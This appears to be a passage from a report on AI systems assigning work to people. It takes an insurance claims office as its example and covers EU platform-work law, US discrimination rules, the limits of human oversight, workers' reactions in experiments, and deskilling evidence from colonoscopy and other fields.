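The European Parliament and Council's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), defines automated decision-making systems to include those that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting people who work through a platform, including decisions about their access to work assignments and how those assignments are organised. This definition is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it covers systems that only support a decision, so a platform can't avoid it by having a dispatcher confirm what the software proposes.

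The directive probably wouldn't cover the insurer's own employees, since it applies to businesses for which organising individuals' paid work is an essential part of the service. It would probably cover an online platform that supplies freelance assessors to insurers. In that case, the freelancer whose work dropped to 10 claims a week could exercise several rights under it.

She could find out the main factors behind the allocation, their relative importance, and how her own behaviour influenced it. She could ask for an explanation of the decision and speak to a contact person with the authority to discuss it. She could also ask for a review, and the platform would have to answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision had infringed her rights, the platform would have to correct it or, if that was impossible, compensate her.

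Two weeks is too long to get back a single ride or claim that went to someone else, so the right is much more useful against a pattern, such as a score that has left her with too little work since March. The platform must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If it finds that decisions have infringed people's rights, or finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or switching it off.

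Under the directive, only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate someone's account or contract, or take "any other decision of equivalent detriment". Software may therefore decide who gets the next claim, but not who loses access to claims. It is unclear whether "equivalent detriment" covers a freelancer whose account is open but who has received no claims for a month. It arguably should, since she is hardly better off than a freelancer whom the platform has suspended. If it does, a platform needs to notice when its allocations add up to a decision that only a person may make.

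The European Parliament and Council also bar platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or inferring her state of health. This would probably rule out allocating work by brain signals, as in the NASA experiment. It also makes it hard for a platform to detect that an assessor is exhausted and send her easier claims, which might have helped her. The ban gives up some possible gains in accuracy and comfort because employers could easily misuse the same information.

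The directive also presumes that platform workers are employees when the facts indicate direction and control. Authorities and courts must consider, among other facts, whether the platform uses automated systems to manage the work. A platform that lets software assign more of the work may therefore strengthen its workers' claim to be employees, entitled to minimum wages and sick pay.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

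The GDPR and the AI Act apply directly, but the Platform Work Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. About ten other states had completed consultations or published plans.

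Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted only three complying states in late November, not including Lithuania, and found that eight, including Germany, had not published a draft. The European Commission can now take late states to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting the EU's whistle-blower rules. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive, and Human Rights Watch suspects some governments are waiting in the hope that it will.

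Until a member state passes a law implementing the directive, a freelancer there generally can't enforce it against a private platform. She can still rely on the GDPR, but she has to show that a decision was fully automated and affected her significantly. For now, her right to an explanation of why she received fewer claims depends on where she works.

### Discrimination law in the United States

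The United States has no comparable federal law on automated work assignment, and the states that have acted on AI at work have mostly extended their discrimination laws. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees because of characteristics such as race or sex. It covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and the "terms, privileges, or conditions of employment". Employers must tell employees when they use AI for these purposes. California's civil rights regulations of October 2025 likewise apply discrimination law to automated systems that affect employment.

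The Illinois law doesn't mention task assignment, but its general phrase about the terms of employment is broad enough to cover some assignments. If a router gave the best-paid claims to men, a woman could argue that it had affected the terms of her employment. If it gave her poorly paid claims because it had misjudged her accuracy, for reasons unrelated to a protected characteristic, neither state's rules would help her. Neither state gives her a right to have a person review the assignment. European law regulates the process a router uses to assign work as well as the discrimination that may result. This gives workers more legal protection, but it also creates work for employers whose routers treat everyone fairly.

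### Whether a duty of oversight protects anyone

Much of this European protection relies on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green objects that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems because people oversee them poorly. A vendor can sell a system that assigns work badly, and an office can defend using it, by pointing to an overseer who corrects very little. Chiodo and colleagues similarly argue that an arrangement meant to protect society can end up protecting the machine, by making the overseer a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for its failures.

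They also think that Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR treat human involvement too simply. In their terms, a person who can only let a process continue or stop it does "trivial monitoring". A person who makes one meaningful choice at the end performs an "endpoint action", and a person whose answers shape the process repeatedly has an "involved interaction". The head of claims could be in any of these positions. He might accept or reject the AI's complete list of allocations, choose between several lists, or, as the AI draws one up, answer questions such as whether an assessor should have a break from fatal accidents. A law that only requires a human overseer doesn't distinguish between these arrangements, although the first gives him far less influence than the last.

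Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and others. An overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on his own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want the oversight to achieve its purpose. Article 14 addresses understanding and power, and Article 26 adds training and authority. A head of claims whose bonus depends on speed might satisfy both articles and still let bad allocations through. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) similarly finds that the two laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

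The Platform Work Directive does somewhat better. It requires platforms to have enough staff for effective oversight and to give them the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects those staff from dismissal and discipline for doing this work. This makes it safer for overseers to act on their judgement, but it can't motivate them to do so.

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and adding a human overseer does not exempt them. This answers part of Green's objection, since a vendor can't lawfully use an overseer as a substitute for a sound system. The rest of the objection stands because a router can meet every general requirement and still misallocate some claims, and the law then depends on someone noticing.

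A second reply is that if the duty were abolished, offices would still use the flawed systems, but nobody would have the authority to reverse a plainly wrong allocation. Even an overseer who catches one serious mistake in ten does some good, provided nobody treats his presence as proof that there were no others.

But overseers can also introduce errors, especially if they overrule the AI whenever they feel certain. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system but doesn't require them to do so often, so an employer could comply while asking its overseers to check the evidence before they override.

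The objection would be much weaker if the law required evidence that oversight works. Before relying on the head of claims, the insurer could mix 100 known misallocations in with ordinary allocations, have him review them all at the pace the job would demand, and count how many errors he corrects and how many good allocations he makes worse. If he found 8 of the 100, a regulator could refuse to count him as a safeguard and require a different arrangement. Article 14 calls for effective oversight, which gives a regulator some basis for asking for such a test, but it does not require the insurer to run one.

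## How people respond to being assigned work by an AI

European law lets an insurer use software to assign claims to its assessors, whether or not they like the idea. But if the assessors resent the software and work badly, using it may not give better results. The insurer also has to weigh any harm to their working lives against any gain in accuracy.

People often say that workers "accept" a system without making clear what they mean. Suppose an AI sends an assessor 30 liability claims on Monday. Her acceptance could mean any of these:

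- Compliance: she settles the claims it sent her.
- Perceived fairness: she thinks it shares out the claims fairly.
- Satisfaction: she likes the work she gets.
- Consent: she has agreed to let an AI assign her work, knowing how it does so and being free to refuse.

A claims assessor who needs the salary may comply with a system she considers unfair. Another may enjoy the claims she is assigned without knowing that an AI chose them, so she is satisfied but has not consented to having an AI assign her work.

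### Images that an AI chose for people

Research on deferral usually assumes that people work equally well whether or not an AI selects their cases. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with 196 people recruited online. Each person sorted 20 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as aeroplane, bear and boat. Two of the three groups saw only images that an AI had passed to them.

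The AI passed an image to a person when it estimated that the person was more likely than it was to be right, a method Raghu and colleagues had tried on eye photographs. It estimated people's chances of being right from earlier answers by online workers.

One group knew that the AI was choosing their images. The AI also chose images for a second group, who did not know it was doing so. A third group received images drawn at random.

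| Group | Correct labels | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Confidence in own ability (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chose the images, and people knew | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| AI chose the images, and people did not know | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

Both groups with selected images did significantly better than the random group on all three measures, and did not differ significantly from each other. The AI alone would have labelled 75.8 per cent of the images correctly, but only 60 per cent of those it passed on. When people labelled those instead, they and the AI together labelled 80.0 per cent of all the images correctly. These figures imply that the AI passed on only about one image in six.

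Most of this is because the AI picked images that people tend to get right, so the higher scores do not show that anyone became better at labelling. Hemmer and colleagues argue that people performed better and were more satisfied because the selection made them more confident in their ability. But participants rated their confidence after labelling all 20 images, so they may have felt confident because the task had gone well. One of the three satisfaction questions also asked how satisfied they were with their own performance, and people will answer that more positively when the images suit them.

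So people probably like getting cases they can handle, but an AI that allocates work won't always send them such cases. If the claims office routes claims by the AI's confidence alone, its assessors may receive the claims that everyone finds hard, and might end up less satisfied than before.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about living under an AI manager. The task took about ten minutes and paid $1.50, and the AI had no influence over anyone's income, hours or career. The study measured satisfaction with this short task, but participants did not say whether the AI had divided the images fairly or whether they would want it to assign their work again. With roughly 65 people in each group, the study also might not have clearly detected a drop in satisfaction of about 0.2 points from knowing about the AI. A drop of that size would have cancelled most of the benefit of suitable images.

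### Handing the schedule to a robot

People can compare ways of assigning work better when they have tried more than one. In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), 24 people each worked with a robot and a human assistant to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Each kit involved two jobs, one to fetch and inspect it and one to build it, for 16 in total. The robot could fetch but not build. Each participant tried three ways of assigning the jobs, in varying order.

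| Who assigned the jobs | Time spent planning | Time spent on the work |
|---|---|---|
| The participant assigned them all | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant chose their own, and the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot assigned them all | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

Giving the robot full control saved nearly six minutes, and more than four fifths of that was planning time. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned everything, and least willing if they had to assign everything themselves. The researchers had expected them to prefer sharing the decision. One participant said that comparing times for three workers was a headache. Another liked that a team leader's ego could not influence the robot's schedule.

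Not everyone agreed. A participant who preferred to assign the jobs found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers. Others wanted the robot to assign the jobs but let people overrule it when they were bored or overwhelmed.

Gombolay and colleagues measured satisfaction and which arrangement people would choose after trying all three. That choice is closer to consent than anything in the image experiment. But participants who assigned every job had to write out a plan for three workers, under several constraints, while someone waited for it. They may have wanted to avoid the planning more than they wanted a robot to manage them. An assessor who swaps one claim with a colleague doesn't have to make such a plan, so the result does not show that she would gladly give up the swap.

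Participants who could choose their own jobs also took on 11 to 12 per cent more work than the robot would have given them. In a second experiment, a human replaced the robot and pretended to plan the work, which the robot's software actually planned. People working with this human did not take on extra work overall. They also felt more liked and appreciated by the human than participants had felt by the robot. But having authority over the schedule improved people's opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the human, perhaps because they expected less of a robot to begin with.

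### Whether software seems fairer than a manager

For paid workers, an important question is whether whoever assigns the work has favourites. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) studied this for 15 days in an Alibaba warehouse in China, in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*. The workers were pickers, who walk between shelves collecting the goods customers have ordered. Half of them scanned a bar code to get each list, and the other half received their lists from a person. According to the Olin Blog, this person secretly followed the same algorithm, so the two groups differed in who seemed to be assigning the work but not in how the lists were assigned.

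Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process about one standard deviation fairer than the other workers did. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average worker in the machine group thought the process fairer than roughly five in six of the others did. The machine group also picked goods 15.6 to 17.9 per cent more efficiently. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the gain was largest among workers who cared most about fairness. A second experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results.

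The researchers caution that the first experiment had only 50 workers. According to UCLA Anderson Review, pickers had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table, so having a person hand out lists was also new to them. Workers may have been faster with the machine because it sped them up or because the person slowed them down. If the difference came mostly from the person slowing them down, an office where nobody suspects the manager of favouritism would gain little by switching to software.

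Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* attributes the effect to workers' belief that the procedure is fair, whether or not the outcomes are fairer. In this warehouse the belief was mistaken, because both groups got their lists from the same algorithm. Perceived fairness is therefore poor evidence of actual fairness. An employer could even exploit this belief by having managers choose who gets which work and displaying their choices on a screen as if an algorithm had made them.

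Pickers' lists also vary much less than insurance claims. An assessor may want the head of claims to know that she is good at handling claims for fatal accidents, or that she has had too many of them lately. Software that treats all assessors alike could seem impartial to her and still assign her claims that don't suit her.

A government office in Peru is a closer comparison to the claims office. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studied 95 legal analysts at the national environmental enforcement agency, who handled 1,405 cases against companies. Managers assigned cases to a randomly chosen group of analysts, and an optimisation program assigned cases to the rest. The agency hoped the program would even out workloads and help analysts finish more cases before their legal deadlines.

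By the end of the year, analysts assigned cases by managers had finished 40.4 per cent of them, and analysts assigned cases by the program had finished about 5 percentage points fewer. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The quality of the work, judged by fines and appeals, did not detectably change.

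The researchers think managers did better because they gave complex cases to experienced analysts. The program had no information about who wrote well or who understood a particular industry, and the agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the program. But managers had fewer analysts than usual to assign work to, which may have helped them choose carefully.

Nobody asked the analysts whether they found the program fair, so resentment might have contributed to the result as well as poor matching. Either way, evening out the work did not raise output here, which is modest evidence against the premise that machine allocation gives better results. The agency had more success with a lighter use of software, showing analysts suggested completion dates. This raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points, mainly for cases that managers had assigned.

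### Compliance and workarounds

Employers can measure compliance more easily than the other kinds of acceptance, because their software records what workers do. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* examines packers in Alibaba's warehouses, who get instructions from software on which box to use and how to fill it. The packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, usually by choosing a larger box. Departing from the instructions took more time on average, and larger boxes use more material.

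*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* identifies two reasons why packers departed from the software's instructions for 6 per cent of packages. In some cases the packer knew something the software did not and had a better solution. In others the packer was avoiding a complicated solution. Neither reason necessarily amounts to a protest against the software. Following the instructions for the other 94 per cent of packages also does not show that packers think the system is fair or have agreed to it.

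This study concerned how to do a job rather than who gets it, but the claims office would have a similar problem interpreting its records. Assessors might hand back 6 per cent of the claims the AI sends them. If colleagues settle those claims more accurately, the assessors are correcting the AI, but if colleagues do no better, the assessors may be avoiding tedious work. An office that punished assessors for every claim they returned would increase compliance but lose the corrections.

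People may also comply while disliking the arrangement. Hemmer and colleagues cite research by Möhlmann and Henfridsson in which some Uber drivers had negative feelings about working "for" an algorithm. Unlike the people who spent ten minutes labelling images, these drivers depended on the software for their earnings. Some of the laboratory experiments Johnson describes also found signs of strain.

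### What managers and the public say

Surveys cover many more workplaces than these experiments. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body of mostly rich countries, reports a survey of employers about software that does managers' tasks. The respondents were over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) from TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD.

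Firms in most of these countries commonly used such software. Managers said it often improved their decisions and made their own jobs more satisfying. But they also worried that nobody was clearly accountable, that the software's logic was hard to follow, and that workers' health lacked protection. Managers have little reason to exaggerate the harm done by tools they find useful, so their concern about health deserves some weight.

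Evidence that algorithmic management harms workers does not show how much of the harm comes from assigning work. The OECD lists 15 uses of algorithmic management, which include allocating activities and assigning clients to workers, but also tracking people's location, measuring their speed and penalizing poor performance. A worker might be content to have software choose her next task but hate having it time her. In practice, she may not be able to have the assignment without the monitoring. For example, software that assigns work using estimates of each worker's accuracy has to record her mistakes.

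The survey also left out the workers managed with the software. It reports only the satisfaction of managers, and a tool that relieves them of awkward decisions may leave their staff with nobody to complain to.

Members of the public want to keep some control when they imagine using AI agents themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 289 American adults who had used AI each judged one task from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than tasks involving health or professional work. People who trusted the agent more or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less. Many were happy for an AI to do much of a task as long as a person stayed involved or had the final say, which the researchers call "bounded autonomy".

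These respondents imagined an AI that works for them. Someone who likes an agent that books her flights may still object to one that decides which claims she reads. The survey therefore measured what people would delegate to an AI, and is only weak evidence of whether they would accept work from one.

A study that the researchers cite is more relevant because it concerns people's own jobs. Shao and colleagues asked workers about 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. In the Lego experiment, by contrast, people readily gave up control over the schedule. They may have done so because building Lego was not their job and they would not have to live with the robot's choices after the experiment.

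### What it would take to show consent

None of these studies measured consent. Half of the Alibaba pickers were wrong about who was assigning their work, and one group in the image experiment did not know that an AI was involved. The Lego builders said which arrangement they would choose, but their answers had no consequences. In a workplace, even an explicit "yes" may mean little if it comes from someone who would lose their job by refusing, or from a freelance assessor who depends on one platform for income.

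Consulting workers may help them, even though an employer can listen to their objections and go ahead without their consent. An OECD presentation says that workers have better outcomes when employers consult them about introducing AI, although those employers may also treat their staff better in other ways.

The claims office could find out more by having its assessors work under the head of claims and under the AI for three months each. The office would show them what information the AI uses and how their workload, error rates and pay changed. The assessors could then vote between the two by secret ballot, and the office would have to commit beforehand to accepting the result. Three months is a guess, but a trial should last long enough for the novelty to fade. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, which reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents, found that researchers have seldom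 examined how such teams develop over the long term.

A majority vote would still leave some assessors with an arrangement they had rejected. The office could let them opt out without losing pay, and the number who did so would be a better measure of consent than any questionnaire. But if those who opt out choose the easy claims for themselves, the AI will have only harder ones to assign to their colleagues.

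## What happens to human skill when an AI selects the cases

Assessors who get only the harder claims don't practise settling routine ones. An experienced assessor may get worse at routine claims, and a new one may never learn to settle them. Either might also judge difficult claims differently because she has forgotten, or never learned, what an ordinary claim looks like. These problems need different remedies. For example, a refresher course could restore a rusty skill, but it wouldn't be enough for a trainee who never had the skill.

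### Harder work and less practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic argument that automation can undermine the skills it still depends on. She wrote about industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator.

The operator of an automated plant spends most of the time watching. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who once controlled the plant smoothly may overcorrect and make it swing around its target. People also recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it up by acting and seeing the results. But the operator has to take over when the plant behaves abnormally, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts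 harder. She also reports a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience.

Only part of this argument applies to the claims office. Its assessors settle claims all day, and they get more practice with hard ones than before. They lose practice with routine claims, which matters if the AI breaks down and 600 of them arrive in a week. It also matters if knowing routine claims helps with unusual ones. An assessor who has seen hundreds of ordinary leaks is more likely to notice one that is undermining a wall.

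If the AI kept the hard claims and passed the easy ones to the assessors, Bainbridge's argument would apply more fully. The assessors would lose the ability to handle exceptions, which they would need whenever the AI failed on one.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors,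 who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian rates cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

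| | Without AI, before exposure | With AI | Without AI, after exposure began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the two periods without AI. But the groups were small, so a real loss could have gone undetected. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

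The Polish result has several possible explanations besides AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients differed from the earlier ones in sex and in their reasons for the examination. The fall in adenoma detection remained after statistical adjustment, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the groups probably also differed in ways the study didn't measure. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Busier doctors may have missed more adenomas simply because they hurried. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change.

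Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but used it less carefully, and they could recover quickly. This would fit the Norwegian result, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days.

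A third study is some evidence against lasting harm. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in how well they worked without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI, and the doctors might have improved over three years anyway.

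Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to treating every such decline as harmful. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can put their attention elsewhere. This becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the abilities that people need when the tool is absent or wrong. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating.

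In all three studies, the doctors examined every patient themselves with help from an AI. When an AI allocates claims, an assessor may get no help with the ones she receives, so she keeps practising independent judgement on those, but she gets no practice with the claims the AI keeps. The colonoscopy studies may therefore overstate the danger to her skill with hard claims and understate it for routine ones. The studies apply most closely to an office where the AI also attaches a proposed answer to each claim it passes on, because assessors there could come to rely on the proposals.

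### Beginners who never learn the work

New assessors usually learn on easy claims, which are the ones an accurate AI keeps. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), citing research by Beane, describes a similar problem in surgery. In robotic surgery, the expert controlled the operation from a console, so trainees were needed less and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to learn. This case is closer to machine allocation than the colonoscopy studies are, because the technology changed who did the work.

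Most research on beginners concerns people who practise with AI. Yao describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary school students did 48 per cent better on maths practice with ordinary ChatGPT, but 17 per cent worse in later exams without it. An AI tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades but did not harm exam results. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better without it later than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more did either well or badly.

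Yao's study follows 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. The site does not record who uses AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. He then linked some users to two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

Among users with no link to those competitions, those who showed this kind of pattern more strongly by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a difference of about 6 per cent of the average gain. Among users who had reached the competitions, the pattern had no clear link to rating gains. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached the university contest, a larger shift towards the pattern before the contest was associated with higher team scores, although this result narrowly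 missed statistical significance.

Yao suggests that some people use AI instead of practising and others use it to practise better, and that qualifying rounds without AI select the second group. His evidence is indirect, since programmers who are improving will also solve more problems at the first attempt. The link between improvement and first-attempt solutions was weaker among contestants who had started before the AI era, which counts somewhat against this alternative explanation. Either way, a good record of AI-assisted work does not show that a trainee can work alone. The claims office could test the trainee without AI before giving her difficult claims.

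Machine allocation can also keep junior staff from improving, a problem that none of these studies tested. In the earlier example, the senior assessor is right on 90 per cent of hard claims and the junior on 50 per cent. A router designed to maximise accuracy on each claim sends every hard one to the senior while she has time, so the junior never improves. Giving the junior 100 of them would lose up to 40 correct decisions. If the practice raised her accuracy to 80 per cent, the office would recover the loss after she had handled another 134 hard claims that would have gone to her anyway, for example because the senior had retired. A router that judges each claim separately will not assign claims for practice, so a person has to write that into the policy.

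### People who come to know the same things

AI can also reduce the variety of what people know. According to Yao's summary of a 2021 paper by Fügener and colleagues, AI advice made people's answers more alike. People became more accurate individually, but they lost some of the knowledge that the AI lacked, and groups that worked with AI were far less effective than groups without it.

AI advice can make a group's majority vote less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. If five assessors are each right on 80 per cent of claims and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 94 per cent of the time. If AI advice raises each of them to 85 per cent but they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 85 per cent of the time.

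This loss would reduce complementarity, which is the reason for sending claims to people. However, the 2021 finding is about the effect of AI advice. An office can avoid that effect by withholding the AI's answer at least until the assessor has written down her own.

### When the mix of cases changes

An AI that chooses a person's cases also changes how often she meets each kind of problem, which can alter her judgement even if she has lost no skill. Psychologists have studied an extreme version of this, in which people search images for something rarely present. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

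Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets become rare, people can still tell them from other things about as well as before. People mainly demand more evidence before reporting a target, so they miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. Radiologists and airport security officers show similar patterns. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people miss rare targets because their attention drifts.

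Demanding more evidence for a rare problem is often reasonable. The odds that a claim is fraudulent, given some suspicious sign, are

$$\text{odds after the sign} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{fraud})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose an altered receipt is 30 times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. If 2 per cent of all claims are fraudulent, a claim with an altered receipt has a 38 per cent chance of being fraudulent. If the AI passes on a selection in which 10 per cent are fraudulent, the chance is 77 per cent. An assessor who sees only that selection and suspects everyone with an altered receipt will usually be right. But if the AI breaks down and she does the same with all the claims, most of the people she suspects for that reason will be honest.

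The opposite can happen to someone who sees only easy cases. In MASAI, radiologists found cancer more than 70 times as often in women with a risk score of 10 as in those with lower scores. If a programme gave these groups to different radiologists, those who read the low-scoring cases might become too slow to suspect cancer. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both kinds of error with examples but does not measure them. In one, a radiologist overlooks a rare form of breast cancer because she has never seen one like it. In the other, a radiologist who has just seen several aggressive cancers overestimates the risk in the next patient.

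Whether people are told the right answers also affects how many problems they report. When they get feedback after each case, long runs of confirmed "nothing there" make them report fewer. But Caruso and colleagues cite research by Levari and others in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and started to include doubtful examples as real ones became rarer. In recent visual search tasks without feedback, people mostly did not shift clearly either way.

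Assessors seldom learn that a claim they paid was fraudulent. If the AI removed nearly all the frauds, assessors might therefore start to see fraud in honest claims. The best-known experiments suggest that they would miss more frauds instead, but the office should test which way their judgement shifts rather than assume this.

### Practice quotas and what they cost

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators can only reproduce faults that people already know about. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduling periods with the AI off and recording separately how well people perform with and without it.

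In the earlier claims office example, a practice quota would send assessors some claims that the AI could have kept. The AI is right on 98 per cent of the 600 high-confidence claims and 80 per cent of the 250 medium-confidence ones. The assessors are right on 85 per cent of claims of every kind.

| Who decides | Claims the assessors read | Claims right |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps all 600 high-confidence claims | 400 | 928 |
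| Assessors also take 60 of those 600 | 460 | 920.2 |
| Assessors take 60 of those 600 and give the AI 60 medium claims | 400 | 917.2 |
| Assessors take 400 claims at random | 400 | 857.8 |

Giving assessors 60 extra claims results in 7.8 fewer correct decisions and adds 15 per cent to their work. The extra claims make up for the lost decisions if they keep the assessors' accuracy on the other 400 claims about 2 points higher than it would otherwise be. Assigning 400 claims at random would give assessors the natural mix, but total correct decisions would fall below the 863 that the AI gets right alone. An office can therefore use a quota to remind assessors what routine claims look like, but it would lose the benefit of routing if it restored the natural mix completely.

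The office could avoid even the loss of 7.8 by having assessors decide the 60 practice claims without seeing the AI's answers, then showing them those answers and putting the AI's answers into effect. This would take only the assessors' time, although the AI will be wrong on about one of the 60 claims and the assessors will learn a mistake from it. They might take less care over claims they knew did not count, so the office should tell them that some claims are for practice but not which ones.

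The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that practice alone is enough to maintain skill. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47 per cent) without it, far more than any office would set as a quota of unaided work. If exposure to AI did cause the decline, this much unaided work did not prevent it. A quota is more likely to help people who have stopped doing a task altogether than people who have become less attentive.

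When targets are rare, the resulting changes in people's judgement are also hard to prevent. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including slowing responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and these also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

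A cheaper measure would be to tell assessors roughly how common fraud is among the claims they receive, and to update them whenever the head of claims moves the threshold. This might help, because how rare people expect a target to be strongly affects how they search for it, but an office would have to test it on its own claims. The office could also give half of its assessors a practice quota for six months, then compare both halves on the same routine and unusual claims with the AI off.

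## Whether people keep an overall view of the work

Even an assessor who knows exactly which claims she will get right knows only about the claims that reach her. In the office where the AI keeps 600 of every 1,000 claims, she and her colleagues read the other 400. Someone needs an overview of all 1,000, because the head of claims can't sensibly move the threshold, or take a category back from the AI, without knowing how well the AI does on the claims it keeps.

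### What people cannot learn from the cases they see

The AI selects the claims people would use to judge it. Because it gives the assessors the doubtful ones, they learn how it performs when its confidence is low. Even if they found that it would have been right on half of those claims, as it predicted, this would not show that it is right on 98 per cent of the claims it keeps.

Mistakes in the claims the AI keeps also attract little attention. A customer may complain if the AI wrongly refuses a claim, but probably won't if it wrongly pays one. If the office lets the AI approve claims but never refuse them, all its mistakes are wrong payments, and the head of claims may not hear of any. An independent source of information sometimes helps reveal mistakes. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a military exercise in which an AI monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a man in a simple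 disguise and gave his camera feed a lower priority. An analyst found him in the footage only after another sensor suggested that he had left the building.

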